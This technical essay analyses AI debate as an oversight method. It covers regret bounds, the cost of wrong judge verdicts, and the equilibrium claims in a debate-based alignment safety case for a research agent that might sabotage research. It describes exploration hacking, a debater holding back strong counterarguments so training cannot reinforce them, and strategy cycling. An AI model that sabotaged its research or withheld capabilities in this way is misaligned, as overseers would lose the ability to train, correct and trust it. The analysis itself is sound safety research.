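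The bound uses Bob's regret because minimising his worst-case losses does not favour any strategy. In the worst case, Alice is irrefutable in every round and all of Bob's strategies lose equally, so always conceding counts as optimal. In one example, a Bob who always concedes gives Alice a one-in-four chance of repeating a false answer forever, while debaters who minimise regret make at most 1.5 mistakes on average. The failure comes from the worst-case criterion, since a Bob trained on his actual win rate would soon learn that objecting raises it.

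Even minimal regret does not guarantee learning. In another example, one question can recur, and the judge always decides it correctly, whatever the debaters argue. The true answer to every other question is no, but only one of two possible arguments is sure to defend it, and Alice doesn't know which. If only these other questions come up, she loses half the rounds, and no strategy does better.

The best Alice can guarantee is losing no more than half the rounds, and she can still guarantee that if she guesses at random on the recurring question. If that question comes up every round, she will keep getting it wrong half the time. Debaters who cooperate to minimise mistakes learn the answer from the first verdict, so they make at most one mistake.

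Lechner and colleagues overstate their result when they describe such cases as impossible to learn with opposed debaters. An opposed Alice could also learn the answer from the first verdict without raising her worst-case regret. The example shows that her objective permits a failure to learn, not that opposition causes one. Cooperation is also hard to reward directly, because nobody sees which answers are mistakes.

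### What wrong verdicts cost

Let $d$ be the most mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can be forced to make when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues show that $k$ wrong verdicts can raise the number of mistakes to the order of $dk$.

Their proof uses a single question and $4d$ possible arguments. Exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge if the true answer is yes, and none does if it is no. The debaters can test two arguments per round, so with $d = 10$ they can test all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between yes and no in the meantime, they make ten mistakes. Now suppose the judge may wrongly reject the convincing argument the first five times. The debaters must then try every argument six times before they can rule out a yes, which takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes. No strategy can avoid growth of this order, though a randomised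 one keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most $16kd$ for any set of judges.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction. If $k$ of these answers are wrong, the best methods make at most about

$$k + \sqrt{kL} + L$$

mistakes, up to constants in the last two terms, where $L$ is a measure of how hard the problem is without errors. Suppose that 1% of the feedback is wrong over 100,000 rounds, and that $L$ and $d$ are both 10. Ignoring constants, an ordinary learner makes about 1,100 mistakes, so its error rate is close to the 1% error rate of its feedback. Debaters could make around 10,000, an error rate of 10%. The difference arises because a wrong verdict can conceal the one argument that would have settled the question, and the debaters have no true answers to correct them.

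The proof of these worst-case results places the judge's errors at the most damaging moments, but errors at random moments can also prevent learning. In another example, all questions have the same answer, and one of the four pairs of arguments on each question misleads the judge. Debaters who argue at random get a correct verdict 75% of the time, so the majority of past verdicts soon reveals the answer, and they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average. If the judge also errs in a randomly chosen third of rounds, whatever the debaters argue, verdicts are right only $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 = 50\%$ of the time and carry no information. The debaters are then wrong on half the questions, however long they continue.

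### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The sketch rests on four claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, the agent rarely errs at such an equilibrium, continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

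The first claim is that neither debater could gain much by adopting any other policy. It concerns the models' whole policies rather than their moves in a single debate. Buhl and colleagues divide the claim into three parts and ask for different evidence for each.

| What the developer must show | Evidence the sketch asks for |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can be in equilibrium | A mathematical proof |
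| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look reasonable |
| This local equilibrium is approximately global | Proof that training can find the global one in realistic time, and evidence that the models haven't avoided better strategies |

The evidence for the second part would not rule out cycling. Bob wins about 47% of the time over the 35 rounds of the flaw-hiding game, close to the equilibrium rate, even though both players' strategies swing more and more widely.

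The third part is the weakest. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient methods can find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is too large for that. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a poor local solution. Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about.

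One of their proposed tests is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence she was not holding back. The same test would expose cycling. In round 34 of the flaw-hiding game, Bob catches Alice half the time, but a Bob trained further against that frozen Alice would catch her 99% of the time. The test can still miss a weakness that Bob's training doesn't find.

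The third claim relies on training that continues during deployment, with debates about the agent's actual outputs. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) points out that when learning and deployment coincide, players need guarantees on their current strategies, not just on their average strategies. This requirement matters less at the low stakes in the sketch, because if small harms add up, the average matters most. But the sketch also relies on the agent being unlikely to take many bad actions within one research run, and cycling between strategies would bunch its errors together.

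The second claim depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to average out during training and worry only about systematic errors. In the last example from Lechner and colleagues, errors that occurred at random times, but always against the truth, did not average out. A developer would therefore need to measure how often judges are wrong as well as whether they are biased.

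Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques. They leave some questions to experiment, including whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium.
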